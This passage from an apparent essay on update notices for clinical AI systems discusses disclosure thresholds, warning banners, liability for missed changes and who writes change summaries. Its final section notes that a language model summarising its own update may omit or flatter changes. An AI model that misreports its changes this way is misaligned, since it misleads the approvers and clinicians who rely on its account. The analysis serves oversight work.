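| Patients over 75 recommended for transfer | 30% | 38% | 8 |
| Younger patients recommended for transfer | 30% | 22% | 8 |

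The changes add up to 17 points, so the maker has to inform the doctors. If the maker had tracked only the overall share of transfers, which stayed at 30%, the total would have been one point and nobody would have heard about the update. The rule therefore works only if the maker tracks the right measures.

Doctors in an emergency cannot read a report, so the notice would appear as a banner in the program they already use. The proposed wording is "transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour". Tapping the banner would show which recommendations had changed, for whom and in which direction, and a full technical record would go to the hospital's managers and auditors. A doctor may have no time to tap, so the banner would be more useful if it gave the direction itself. "More patients over 75 will now be recommended for transfer" takes no longer to read.

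Comparing each update with the version that first entered service means that a series of small changes will eventually trigger a notice. But suppose the doctors get used to the higher number of transfers, and a year later another update brings the figures back to where they started. The rule would require no notice because the figures match the original version's, even though the doctors would see a change of 17 points. Makers could catch such changes by also comparing each update with the version that users were last told about.

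The proposal is also meant to settle who is responsible for a missed change. Ferrario and Hatherley imagine a junior doctor who does not know that the system was updated four days earlier and follows its advice to monitor a patient. The patient, who should have been sent to the specialist centre, gets worse. The maker can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

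Under Ferrario and Hatherley's rule, the maker would have a documented responsibility for any decision that an update was too small to report. This is an improvement because a court or regulator could review that decision. Their treatment of reported updates is less convincing. They hold that once users have acknowledged a notice, later decisions rest on appropriate reliance. But a doctor can dismiss a banner in a second while a patient is waiting, and the hospital may then treat the dismissal as proof that the doctor understood. They leave the question of how different notices affect the way people use a system to future research. The notice also gives the doctor no chance to refuse the update.

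### Who writes the summary

Language models write the descriptions in most of these methods, and often grade them too. An approver who relies on such a description has to trust the model that wrote it instead of trusting the new version's weights directly. That model may leave out a change, misread it or describe it too favorably. If it shares an origin with the updated model, it may also share its faults. In the method by Goel and colleagues, the updated model itself writes the description, so the training that caused a problem could also distort the description of it.

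Asking another language model to check the summary helps only if it makes different mistakes from the model that wrote it. Kempf and colleagues caution that such judges can be unreliable and that people should verify the most important findings themselves. How easily they can do so depends on how specific the wording is. A claim that the new version "produces better responses" is too vague to check. People can check a claim that it uses more tables by counting them, and a claim that it sends more elderly stroke patients to a specialist centre by running a few dozen past cases through both versions.
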